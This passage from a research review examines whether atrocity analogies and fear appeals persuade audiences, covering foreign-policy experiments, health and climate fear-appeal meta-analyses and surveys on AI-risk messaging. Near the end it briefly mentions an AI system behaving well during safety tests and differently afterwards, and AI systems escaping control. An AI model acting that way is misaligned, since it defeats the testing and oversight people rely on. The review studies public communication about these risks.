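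The remaining histories were written to separate leaders from their countries, for example by emphasising Churchill as a leader but the United States as a country, but this mostly failed. Of the 50 students who gave one clear match for both Bush and the United States, 44 matched them to a leader and that leader's own country. When the emphasis was split, students tended to choose the emphasised leader and that leader's country, even though the text had emphasised a different country.

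The students' match for the United States also affected their match for Saudi Arabia. Among students who matched the modern United States to its wartime self, 6 of the 11 who found a match for Saudi Arabia chose Britain. None of the 15 who had already matched the United States to Britain chose Britain for Saudi Arabia.

A short account of Hiroshima could steer an audience in the same way. Readers may match AI researchers to the bomb's designers and blame the laboratories if the account is mainly about the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, but look for the danger in government if it is mainly about Truman. However, Spellman and Holyoak measured only how students interpreted the analogy, not whether it changed their views on the war.

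In *Historical analogies, generational effects, and attitudes toward war*, Howard Schuman and Cheryl Rieger used national survey data from the same war to study whether Americans thought the Second World War or Vietnam was more relevant to Iraq. People's choice of analogy was strongly related to their support for the war, but they may well have chosen the one that suited an opinion they already held.

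### Analogies that changed few minds

Outside foreign policy, the evidence that analogies persuade people is mixed. In *Are Policy Analogies Persuasive?*, Barnes and Hicks (2022) used surveys they ran in 2018 and 2019 to study the claim that a government, like a household, has to live within its means. This isn't a historical analogy, but there are theoretical reasons to expect it to be unusually persuasive, and commentators often use it to explain why voters accept spending cuts. Blair and colleagues nevertheless count the results as evidence that analogies have weak effects or none.

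They put Blumenau and Lauderdale's *The variable persuasiveness of political rhetoric* (2024) in the same category. The paper found that appeals to authority were among the most persuasive kinds of argument, which fits how well Richards's experts did.

An analogy may change what people consider relevant without changing which policy they support. In an experiment from *Metaphorical Accounting*, participants received the same information about the federal budget, but some read that it resembled a household's budget and others read that it didn't. Those who read about the resemblance gave more weight to a presidential candidate's personal finances. By the same logic, a comparison with the Nuremberg trials might make people more interested in which AI executives are to blame without making them more interested in licensing.

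Foreign policy may suit analogies better because people know less about it than about their own household budgets. Participants also couldn't have formed opinions beforehand about the crises in Blair and colleagues' study, because these were hypothetical. That may be why the analogies generally worked on both Democrats and Republicans. By contrast, Blair and colleagues note that comparing Chile's police to Pinochet's regime increased support for reform only among people already inclined towards it, such as those on the left.

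### What carries over to AI

These experiments didn't test whether the same analogy works for a speaker without authority, and most people who compare AI to an atrocity aren't presidents. Richards held office, had consulted advisers and was explaining a decision, while an AI campaigner is usually asking someone else to make one. People responded about equally whether or not Richards belonged to their party, which is weak evidence that they may not need to feel loyal to the speaker. A campaigner whom listeners have never heard of might even gain more than a president from seeming knowledgeable, if the analogy is accurate.

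If Ghilani and colleagues are right about uninformed people, the public's limited knowledge of AI makes an analogy somewhat more effective. But the effect they found was small even in that group. Richards also didn't have to persuade anyone that the danger was real, because satellite images in the Taiwan crisis showed Chinese forces in position to attack.

The failed Iran analogies give reason to doubt that invoking Hiroshima would build support for AI safeguards. Hiroshima may be a reason not to race to build AI, as Vietnam was a reason not to overthrow a government, but it isn't an argument for incident reporting or independent tests. Richards's Bosnian analogy worked better, probably because the past and present cases had the same remedy. Few atrocities match AI safeguards in this way, because the perpetrators intended the harm and a safety test wouldn't have stopped them.

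AI campaigners can also cite experts, as the 2023 extinction statement did by collecting their signatures. In the Taiwan crisis experiment, citing experts worked about as well as an analogy with Nazi Germany, and it doesn't involve comparing anyone to a Nazi. An analogy might still attract more attention, but these experiments can't show that because participants had agreed to read whatever the researchers gave them.

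Participants also heard only one analogy each. In the debate before the Gulf War, people who heard the Hitler analogy also heard the Vietnam one, and someone who compares AI to Hiroshima can expect an opponent to talk about winning the Manhattan Project. The gain of 7.4 percentage points may therefore be close to the most a speaker could expect when an opponent can reply.

The power calculation gives a rough idea of how large an AI experiment would have to be. Suppose researchers compare a plain warning with versions that mention Hiroshima or a pandemic, and answers vary about as much as they did in the Congo study. They would need almost 1,800 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference between the Hiroshima and plain versions. Detecting a difference half that size between the Hiroshima and pandemic versions would take about four times as many people, or roughly 7,100.

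## Trials of frightening messages on health and climate

An atrocity analogy is partly a fear appeal, so trials of other frightening messages should offer some evidence about its effects. Researchers have run hundreds of these trials, mostly about health. Typically, one group sees a frightening message about smoking, HIV or cancer, another sees a milder message or none, and researchers compare what people in each group then think, plan or do.

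Health organisations draw opposite conclusions from this work. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

### How much fear achieves on average

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials and gives the more precise ones more weight. Witte and Mike Allen published an influential one, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, in 2000. *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004) condenses its main results in French. Peters, Ruiter and Kok used much stricter rules for including trials in *Threatening communication* (2013). *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) covers the largest collection of trials. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examines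 what happens when a message also says that the remedy works or is easy to carry out.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Outcomes | Average effect of more fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Witte | More than 100 articles | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour, each measured separately | *r* = .14, .11 and .15 (*d* of roughly 0.2 to 0.3) |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 studies | Behaviour | *d* = 0.31 when efficacy was high, no reliable effect when it was low |
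| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined | *d* = 0.29 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | Intentions and behaviour | *d* = 0.31 |

These effects are small, and the last two figures are similar partly because they share data. The 2022 analysis includes just over half of the sample from the 2015 one, and Dolores Albarracín worked on both.

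Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that there are no known circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. That is true of the averages for the categories they studied, but effects in individual trials ranged from a *d* of −1.57 to one of 3.01. Small samples account for some of this variation, but chance doesn't explain most of it, so a campaigner can't assume that a particular message will perform like the average.

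One of the trials in their collection suggests why results vary so much. In 1974 Smart and Fejer tested frightening messages about drugs. The messages about marijuana had a *d* of −0.05 among people who didn't use it and −0.17 among people who did, neither clearly different from zero. A message about a fictional drug had a *d* of 1.66. Presumably nobody had an opinion about the fictional drug or knew anyone who had taken it without harm. A warning about AI may likewise have more effect on someone who has never thought about an AI takeover than on someone who uses a chatbot every day.

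Allen and Witte found that fear appeals changed behaviour about as much as attitudes, but more recent work gives less reason for confidence that they change behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes to vaccination and intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies checked whether people got the vaccine, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

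Messages about driving show a similar gap. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combined 13 experiments and found that threatening messages made people much more afraid (*r* = .64). But across the 27 driving samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was only *d* = 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. If a Hiroshima comparison made people more worried about AI, that alone would be poor evidence that they would act on that worry.

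### Whether fear needs a remedy

Peters and colleagues argued that most of the trials could not test the theory behind fear appeals. To find out whether threat works only alongside efficacy, researchers have to vary both and test all four combinations, such as a strong threat with a convincing remedy and the same threat without one. Peters and colleagues included only studies that did this and also measured behaviour.

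In the six studies that qualified, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy (people's confidence that they can eliminate the threat) was high, and higher efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was strong. The effect of efficacy under strong threat was the larger of the two (*d* = 0.71). In Sciencer (2016), one of the three researchers explains the analysis to people who design health campaigns and makes the same methodological point, that a trial can show whether fear is effective only if it also raises efficacy.

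The average effect of frightening messages depends on which trials are included. In an invented example, 10% of people get a vaccine if nobody frightens them. A frightening message leaves that rate at 10% among people who doubt that the vaccine works but raises it to 20% among people who trust it. If half the trials recruit doubters and half recruit people who trust the vaccine, the average gain is 5 percentage points. Researchers who ran a meta-analysis of all the trials would conclude that fear works, even though the message had no effect in half the trials.

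Tannenbaum and colleagues included many more trials and found that fear appeals worked with or without a statement about efficacy. The average effect size (*d*) was 0.43 with one and 0.21 without. They therefore rejected the claim that frightening messages backfire without such a statement, but accepted the weaker claim that the statement makes them more effective.

This doesn't quite refute Peters and colleagues, because a message can leave out the remedy when the audience already knows it. Drivers, for example, already know how to slow down. Some of the 0.21 may therefore come from people who were already confident that they could protect themselves, which few people are when the threat is extinction from AI.

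Bigsby and Albarracín separately analyzed messages that cast doubt on the remedy, which provide a harder test. Messages stating that the recommended action might not work, for example because people can catch HIV even when they use a condom, still had an average *d* of 0.23 in 17 comparisons. This counts against the idea that fear does nothing without a reliable remedy. Messages stating that the action was difficult had an average of 0.09 in 10 comparisons, which could easily be zero. That result is more worrying for AI campaigners, since a reader who believes that ordinary people can't influence AI companies resembles someone who has just heard that the recommended action is very hard.

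Saying that the remedy works did help, with an average *d* of 0.35 for messages that said so and 0.18 for those that didn't. Telling people they could carry it out made no difference. The average was 0.29 with this reassurance and 0.31 without it.

The second of these findings is less secure than it looks. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one experiment that varied the two kinds of reassurance independently and measured intentions or behaviour. In it, Wurtele and Maddux (1987) encouraged women to exercise. The effect of the threat was *d* = 1.42 when the message contained no reassurance, 0.75 when it said that exercise works, −0.11 when it said that exercise is easy to take up, and 1.22 when it said both. Each figure comes from 40 women, and no theory of fear appeals predicts that order. The rest of the evidence comes from comparing experiments that also differed in topic and audience.

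Telling people that they are capable is also different from convincing them. Bigsby and Albarracín cite a meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues of attempts to change how people think and feel about risks, including some that weren't fear appeals. Where these attempts raised people's belief in both the remedy and themselves, the average *d* was 0.98, compared with 0.38 where they raised only belief in the remedy. These averages are based on only seven and eight results. Still, self-efficacy may matter a great deal even if a reassuring sentence does little to increase it.

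Both sides would advise an AI campaign to name a safeguard and explain why it would work. They disagree about a campaign that doesn't name one. Tannenbaum and colleagues would expect it to help a little, while Peters and colleagues would expect it to achieve nothing.

### Adding more fear, and mentioning death

Most of these trials compare a frightening message with a mild one or with none. A warning about AI extinction is already frightening, so comparing moderately frightening messages with very frightening ones is a better guide to what a Hiroshima comparison would add. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples that allowed this comparison. The average *d* was −0.05, with a margin of error from −0.34 to 0.24.

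Extra fear therefore had no detectable benefit, though the margin of error includes a modest gain or a slightly larger loss. It isn't clear whether the very frightening messages actually frightened people more. Only 71 of the 248 samples in the collection included a direct measure of fear, and research teams may have labelled the same level of fear differently, some as "high" and others as "moderate".

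The kind of threat seems to matter more. Messages that raised only severity (how bad the harm would be) had an average *d* of 0.23, compared with 0.39 for those that also raised susceptibility (how likely the harm was to happen to the reader). On behaviour alone, the effect of raising only severity could have been zero. This is discouraging for atrocity analogies, which mainly describe how terrible something was. Campaigners might do better if they also explained why a loss of control over AI could plausibly happen and affect the reader.

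Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction warnings fail because they make people think about dying. The trials also provide some evidence about this, since 89 of the 248 samples involved a message that used the word "death". When researchers measured the results on the same day, these messages had an average *d* of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that didn't use the word.

Tannenbaum and colleagues treated these averages as equal because their confidence intervals overlap slightly, and they report that a regression analysis led to the same conclusions. But confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the averages is statistically significant. These averages differ by 0.18, with a margin of error of about 0.15, so the difference is probably not just chance. More than two weeks later, the averages were 0.35 and 0.46, a difference that could easily be chance.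 This pattern is roughly what terror management theory would predict if people push away the thought of death only at first.

There are good reasons not to rely on this pattern. Nobody randomly assigned the word "death" to some messages and not others, so the messages that used it may have differed in other ways. Results measured between one day and two weeks later showed a strong opposite pattern, though only five samples from that period included the word. Even on the first day, messages that mentioned death worked better than milder messages or none, though less well than other fear appeals, and they didn't make most people turn away.

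The difference was larger when a message asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as tanning. The average *d* was −0.11 when such messages mentioned death and 0.48 when they didn't, although the 0.48 comes from only six samples. Asking engineers who take pride in building AI to stop is a similar request, so reminders of death may be particularly unhelpful with them.

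### Climate messages

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than flossing does, because one person's actions can't prevent it and the remedies include laws. But researchers have run far fewer fear-appeal trials on such subjects. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average *d* of 0.24 across 13 samples on environmental or social issues. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average of only 0.06 across 11 comparisons.

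Bigsby and Albarracín left out attitudes, so one explanation is that frightening environmental messages change what people think more than what they plan or do. However, the averages for particular topics are unstable. For cancer, the same two meta-analyses report 0.16 and 0.55, and this time the second analysis gives the higher figure.

Two experiments by Meijnders and colleagues on the risks of carbon dioxide emissions suggest that the quality of the argument may matter. In one, the effect of fear was *d* = 0.47 when the message made strong arguments and −0.27 when it made weak ones. Each figure came from 54 people, so the difference may be due to chance, and it didn't appear in the other experiment, where the figures were 0.47 and 0.46. If the difference is real, fear may make some people more critical of a bad argument. That would make comparing AI to the Holocaust risky, because the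 comparison is frightening and many readers will find it weak.

The most informative climate study is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* by Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), who tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One of them was a "doom and gloom" text about the effects of climate change. Others asked people to write a letter to a member of a future generation, or tried to make climate change feel closer to home. The researchers measured four outcomes, and a different approach came out ahead on each of the first three:

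| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Letter to a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share climate information | Negative emotions ("doom and gloom") | 12.1% |
| Planting trees through a tedious task | None | No increase, and several interventions reduced it |

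For the last outcome, participants searched pages of numbers for particular digits, and the researchers paid for a tree for each page completed. Some interventions may have lowered the total simply because participants had already spent time on them and were tired of the survey. Even so, the frightening text did best on sharing, which took the least effort of the outcomes, and it wasn't the best way to increase policy support.

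This is probably the closest large-scale evidence on what a frightening AI message would do. It suggests that a Hiroshima comparison could spread widely without adding much support for a testing law. The effects were small and largely confined to people who weren't climate sceptics. But the frightening text described the effects of climate change, not a historical atrocity, and most participants had heard about climate change many times. The idea of extinction from AI is newer to most people, so a first warning might have a larger effect, as the message about the fictional drug did.

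A much smaller study has had more influence on the idea that dire warnings backfire. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that such warnings threaten the belief that the world is just. People who believe that everyone gets what they deserve would find it easier to doubt a catastrophe that harms innocent children than to give up that belief. In the first experiment, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either devastating consequences or possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the dire ending increased scepticism about global warming and the hopeful one reduced it.

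In the second experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences that suggested the world was either just or unjust, then watched frightening videos about global warming. Those given the "just world" sentences became more sceptical and less willing to reduce their carbon emissions. Because the researchers assigned the sentences at random, this is better evidence about the cause than the results based on the students' existing beliefs.

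A reminder of Hiroshima or the Holocaust is evidence that terrible things happen to innocent people. If the theory is right, someone who accepts this might find an AI catastrophe easier to believe, while someone who resists it might reject the whole message. But the two experiments, with 97 and 45 participants, were too small for their results to guide a campaign. The two versions of the article also differed in whether they offered solutions, so Witte's model could explain the first experiment without reference to justice.

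### Resistance, blame and who is speaking

Allen and Witte found that stronger fear appeals produced more agreement but also more defensive reactions, such as denial, avoidance and reactance (*r* = .20). People who reacted defensively were less likely to accept the advice. So a message can have a positive average effect and still make some of its audience more resistant, which matters if they include the people a campaign most needs.

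In *The Nature of Psychological Reactance Revisited* (2013), Stephen Rains examined reactance across 20 studies with nearly 5,000 participants. The results supported Dillard and Shen's account of reactance as a blend of anger and critical thoughts. Researchers could therefore measure both to test whether an AI message provokes reactance, without waiting for people to do the opposite of what they are asked.

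One common way to reduce reactance is to remind people that the choice is theirs. In Bessarabova's experiments, this helped after forceful messages but could do harm after mild ones. A likely reason is that people who hadn't felt pressured start to wonder why the speaker is bringing up their freedom. If so, adding "you can make up your own mind" might reduce some of the reactance to a demanding message about Hiroshima, but a calm account of the conquest of Mexico would be better without it.

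No such reminder is likely to help when the message blames the audience. In the experiment by Kim, Levine and Allen, insults pushed people further from the speaker's position. The health trials contain few outright insults, but many of them criticise something that the audience does, and some of these audiences reacted badly. The collection that Tannenbaum and colleagues assembled includes these contrasts:

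- In a 1966 trial that urged people to have a medical check, fear had a *d* of −1.57 among smokers and −0.02 among non-smokers.
- In a 1999 trial about condoms, it had a *d* of −0.68 among people who didn't use them and 0.66 among people who regularly did.
- In a trial about drunk driving, it had a *d* of −1.07 among people committed to the habit and 0.01 among others.

These groups were small, between 27 and 52 people, and the examples are not typical. Across the whole collection, frightening messages worked about as well on people who hadn't yet changed their behaviour (0.30) as on people who already had (0.34). Still, the examples show that a message can work on people who already behave as the speaker wants and backfire on the people it is meant to change.

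Research that Allen and Witte describe suggests how this happens. Liberman and Chaiken found that people were more critical of the frightening parts of a message than of the reassuring parts, and that this bias was stronger among people the threat applied to. An AI company employee who reads a comparison with Eichmann's colleagues has a strong motive to look for its many flaws.

The speaker's reputation matters too, though not consistently. In a 1975 experiment by Fukada, frightening messages encouraged women to get tested for syphilis. The researchers varied both the credibility of the source and the efficacy of the remedy, with 76 women behind each figure:

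| | Less credible source | More credible source |
|---|---|---|
| **Low efficacy** | *d* = −0.19 | *d* = 0.58 |
| **High efficacy** | *d* = 0.31 | *d* = 0.89 |

A credible source helped the message at least as much as an effective remedy did. But two later experiments in the same collection found only small differences between more and less credible sources, in opposite directions. AI companies that warn about their own products may have a credibility problem, but these trials don't show how much it would weaken their warnings.

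Critics often dismiss warnings about AI as attempts to scare people. Another of Fukada's experiments, from 1983, tested whether a message still works when people know it is meant to frighten them. Some of the women learned in advance that the message would try to frighten them, persuade them, or both. The message worked in every group, with a *d* between 0.55 and 1.10. Knowing that it was meant to persuade may have weakened its effect slightly, but knowing that it was meant to frighten apparently didn't. An AI warning would probably lose more of its effect, because people would hear about the scare tactic from an opponent who also disputes the facts, rather than from a neutral experimenter.

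### Acting alone and acting together

About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health. Most health messages recommend something a person can do alone, such as using a condom or getting a vaccine. The action mainly benefits that person, who is safer even if nobody else follows the advice.

AI safeguards need many people to support a law or an agreement, so the relevant belief is collective efficacy, the confidence that people acting together can bring about change. This confidence depends on whether people expect enough others to join in, officials to respond, and the resulting rule to reduce the danger.

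The two kinds of efficacy can feel very different, as some rough numbers illustrate. Suppose a vaccine reduces someone's risk of a disease by 90%. A warning about the disease can tell people that. Now suppose a campaign of 100,000 phone calls would raise a safety bill's chance of passing from 20% to 30%, and the law would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe. The campaign would reduce the risk by 5%, which is a large benefit for everyone, but each call would reduce it by an average of only one part in two million. Callers would therefore find the campaign's combined effect more encouraging than the effect of their own call.

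To support a licensing law in a survey, people need to believe that licensing would work, but they don't need confidence in their own abilities, since ticking a box is easy. Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that it helps to tell people an action would work is therefore relevant to AI surveys. An AI message could explain, for example, how independent testing would catch a dangerous system before its release. Getting people to call a legislator is harder, because they also have to believe that enough others will call.

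In the health trials, fear appeals had an average *d* of 0.43 when they recommended something people could do once, such as getting a vaccination, and 0.21 when they recommended a habit, such as regular exercise. This is somewhat encouraging for a campaign that asks people to make a single phone call before a vote, since that is also a one-time action. Following AI policy for years is more like regular exercise, and fear would probably do less to sustain it.

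The effect of a frightening message may also depend on whom it threatens. In a 1965 experiment, Powell described a danger to the listener, to the listener's family or to the nation. The *d* was −0.52 for the listener, 0.84 for the family and 0.01 for the nation. Each figure comes from fewer than 30 men, so the experiment isn't reliable evidence that a threat to the family works better than one to the nation. An experiment on AI messages could easily test whether the group threatened matters. The question is relevant because "humanity" is an even larger group than a nation, and most atrocity analogies describe thousands or millions of victims.

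An atrocity analogy could also weaken collective efficacy, depending on which part of the history it uses. The usual lesson of the Rwandan genocide is that governments were warned and failed to act, which is a reason to expect them to fail again. A story about people who organised and succeeded would be more encouraging. In the experiments by Blair and colleagues, recalling American airstrikes in Bosnia made people more confident that airstrikes would work in Myanmar. But this was confidence in a government that already had the means to act, and the public only had to approve. AI campaigners have to persuade people that public pressure can make a reluctant government act, which neither the health trials nor the Bosnia experiments tested.

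## Experiments with messages about AI risk

Researchers have also tested warnings about AI itself, so there is less need to extrapolate from studies of vaccines or foreign policy. Participants in these experiments read articles, headlines or stories about AI, then answered questions about the danger and sometimes about regulation. None of the experiments varied whether the warning mentioned a historical atrocity, so they show only how people respond to a frightening message about AI.

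Most of the fieldwork dates from 2023 and 2024, when far fewer Americans on the political left worried about AI ending humanity than do now.

### Fear, hope and regulation

A master's student at Oxford randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a version of an article explaining that AI is advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe if someone misuses it or it gets out of control. The fearful version covered only the risks, the hopeful version highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read no article. The survey borrowed questions from a 2023 poll, so it took place that year or soon after.

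The fearful article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. On a seven-point scale of existential risk, 9% of people who read the fearful article chose the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. Each group had about 300 people, so this is roughly 27 people compared with 6, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The share of the fearful article's readers who chose the lowest rating was a third of the control group's.

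This is evidence against the idea that people automatically shut out talk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues report a ranking of messages in which existential risk came last, but a message that people dislike can still change their minds. However, the participants could have stopped reading if they had seen the message outside a survey.

The fearful article was also less credible than the others, which reduced its effect on perceived risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose fear adds 0.6 points to perceived risk and lost credibility subtracts 0.1, for a net increase of 0.5. If a Hiroshima comparison adds another 0.1 through fear but subtracts another 0.2 through lost credibility, the article is more frightening but the net increase falls to 0.4.

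The student then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support. The hopeful one had the highest average, but the differences among the three weren't statistically significant. Groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 (Cohen's *d*), so a smaller one could easily have gone undetected.

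People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation. The hopeful article aroused less fear, but apparently made up for it by being more credible and by making regulation seem more likely to work, as Witte's model would predict. But the fearful article also increased support, even though it offered no remedy. This fits Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding that fear appeals can help without one. The survey question itself supplied a remedy, which may have mattered.

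The fearful article, however, had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less supportive of one. A campaign for a pause might therefore gain more from a frightening comparison than a campaign for a regulator would. The fearful and hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would read about AI risk or discuss it.

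The student warned that the study had tested too many things without firm hypotheses and that the statistical analysis was somewhat messy. The student also wrote the articles, one for each tone, so differences other than tone may have affected the results. The experiment randomised the articles but not the emotions readers felt, so people who already thought AI was dangerous may have felt more afraid as they read, which would make fear look more influential than it was.

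A larger experiment, published in Science Communication in 2025, also found that a negative article increases support for regulation. In May 2024, the researchers surveyed a panel of Americans matched to the census. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, others read a parallel article on its risks, and a control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The article on risks covered everyday matters such as jobs, medical errors, surveillance and children's schooling.

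| Change on a seven-point scale, compared with the control group | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will improve jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No reliable change | +0.21 |
| Agreement that scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | No reliable change | +0.31 |
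| Trust in science to overcome problems | No reliable change | −0.22 |

The negative article changed beliefs about AI's effects almost four times as much as it changed support for regulation. It also reduced trust in science, which could be a problem for campaigners who rely on scientists to deliver the warning and run safety tests.

The paper reports the same pair of figures for two questions, one about supporting AI development and one about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but this rule couldn't apply to the control group, which had no article to read. The groups may therefore have differed in patience as well as in what they read.

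Shorter warnings may have a much smaller effect. In 2021 Bingaman and colleagues showed some people a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for AI was 55% in this group and 58% in a group that did not see the sentence. An atrocity analogy in a speech or an interview may also last only a sentence, so its effect is probably smaller than that of a 400-word article.

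### One victim or many

Atrocity comparisons often rely on the number of dead. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* gives a reason to doubt that large numbers are the best way to raise concern. It summarises an experiment that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis, with 1,794 participants from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant read one short story about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or chemical weapons that AI had helped design. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics about the scale of the problem. The researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT in June 2023, then edited them for consistency.

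All the stories increased concern, and those about a single victim increased it slightly more than the others. The difference was 0.06 on the study's measure of concern, with a margin of error from about 0.01 to 0.11. Participants found the single-victim stories more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06, while how controllable the risk seemed accounted for almost none.

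Ward and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that vividness fully explains the difference. The unexplained part was 0.02, but its margin of error includes effects as large as the one they attribute to vividness. They also didn't vary vividness separately from the number of victims, so readers may have rated a story as vivid because it had already worried them.

The direction of the result fits a good deal of research on charity, in which people give more to one identified person than to a large group. Psychologists call the decline in sympathy as numbers rise "compassion fade", and Västfjäll and colleagues found that it can begin with the second victim. If it applies here, the claim that AI could kill more people than the Holocaust relies on the kind of comparison that readers find hardest to feel. But Firestone and colleagues found that the death toll did more than an individual's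 story to make most Germans want to act.

Describing one survivor of Hiroshima instead of the whole city would make the bombing vivid, but not necessarily the danger from AI. In the experiment, the single victim had been harmed by the same technology that readers later rated, so the experiment did not test whether the vividness of a past event carries over to a different danger.

These experiments suggest that a vivid warning doesn't need to refer to a historical event. The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only hypothetical one, while the others came from news reports. The subject may explain the result, since a nerve agent is deadlier than a deepfake, but readers evidently didn't need a real death to find a story compelling.

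Ward and colleagues acknowledge that extinction is difficult to present this way, because it would affect billions of people and hasn't happened. They suggest easier images, such as AI systems earning money and renting hardware until they have a "population" of billions. The experiment didn't test that image, which also has no identifiable victim. They also warn against being too vivid, and think the television series *Chernobyl* may have gone too far in its portrayal of nuclear power.

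Focusing on one person can also distract readers from the policy that caused the harm. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI tool that uses stories to help people imagine their own lives under different decisions about science funding. The stories made the consequences concrete but sometimes left the institutions and policy causes abstract. In the first study, 13% of the comments about the stories' shortcomings described thinking about a personal predicament instead of science funding policy. Similarly, a reader moved by one victim of an AI-designed weapon might want the attacker caught without thinking about what the AI company should have tested.

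### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation and bias. An atrocity comparison might make this worse, since almost any present harm looks minor beside Hiroshima. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction argument in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, conducted between February and June 2024. Most participants were American, and 1,500 were British.

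Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. The table compares people who saw the existential-risk headlines with the control group.

| Rating | February | May | June |
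|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses and corrected for the number of tests, because a few of so many would look significant by chance. Both increases in the first row remained significant after the correction, as did the February increase in the second row. The drop of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed the corrected threshold and didn't reappear in June, when the sample was larger.

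Extinction headlines therefore made people take existential risk more seriously without consistently making them care less about other harms. But this finding covers only individual readers. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't show whether the same stories draw funding, expertise or regulators' attention away from present harms. A legislature has limited time, so its members could neglect bias in hiring software even if every voter still worried about it.

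People also rated AI as less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and existential harm as less likely, but they expected both to have about the same impact if they occurred. This suggests that warnings about existential harm mainly have to overcome doubts about whether AI could cause it and how likely it is.

It is strange to rate human extinction as no more significant than job losses or misinformation. People may give any serious problem a high score, or they may not have really imagined extinction. If they hadn't, a vivid comparison could help them do so.

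Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about a petition for responsible AI development and about AI policies, but their article is mostly about perceptions of risk.

### A warning that mentions the bomb

The "Doomsday" packet in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, which Betty Li Hou and colleagues fielded between January and May 2026, is the closest thing to a historical comparison in these experiments. Its three articles suggested that AI might soon be as powerful as nuclear weapons, and described how the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov vetoed the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962. They also covered Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google to warn about the technology. Hinton used to justify risky work by paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer's remark that when something is "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. The packet didn't mention Hiroshima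 or the people who died there.

The 97 people who read it came away with a worse opinion of AI's impact on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change in opinion with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 for social impact and 37 for safety testing. A larger factor means stronger evidence that opinions changed, but not necessarily a larger change.

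The loss of confidence in testing matters because independent testing is one of the main safeguards that campaigners want. In Witte's terms, the packet may have raised perceived threat and lowered perceived response efficacy at the same time. The text gives readers a reason to doubt testing when it warns that an AI system could behave well during safety tests and differently afterwards, as Volkswagen's cars did with emissions tests. A campaigner who uses that argument should probably explain how better tests could catch such a system.

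But the result on testing is less certain than the Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so the later questions may have invited more sceptical answers. Readers of the study's other packets answered the same questions and could have served as a comparison group, but the analysis of the Doomsday packet left them out. The finding on social impact doesn't have this problem, because that question stayed the same.

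Much of the packet was about AI systems escaping control, but the evidence on whether it made readers more worried about losing control was inconclusive. The packet also had little or no effect on whether readers held users or developers responsible for harm, even though it named companies and described the race between them.

Readers also described a chatbot in more human terms after finishing the packet. An atrocity analogy might encourage this further, since it gives the AI the role of a perpetrator. However, the evidence for the packet's effect is uncertain, because the paper calls it strong but reports a Bayes factor of 2.671, and elsewhere describes a factor of 2.893 as weak.

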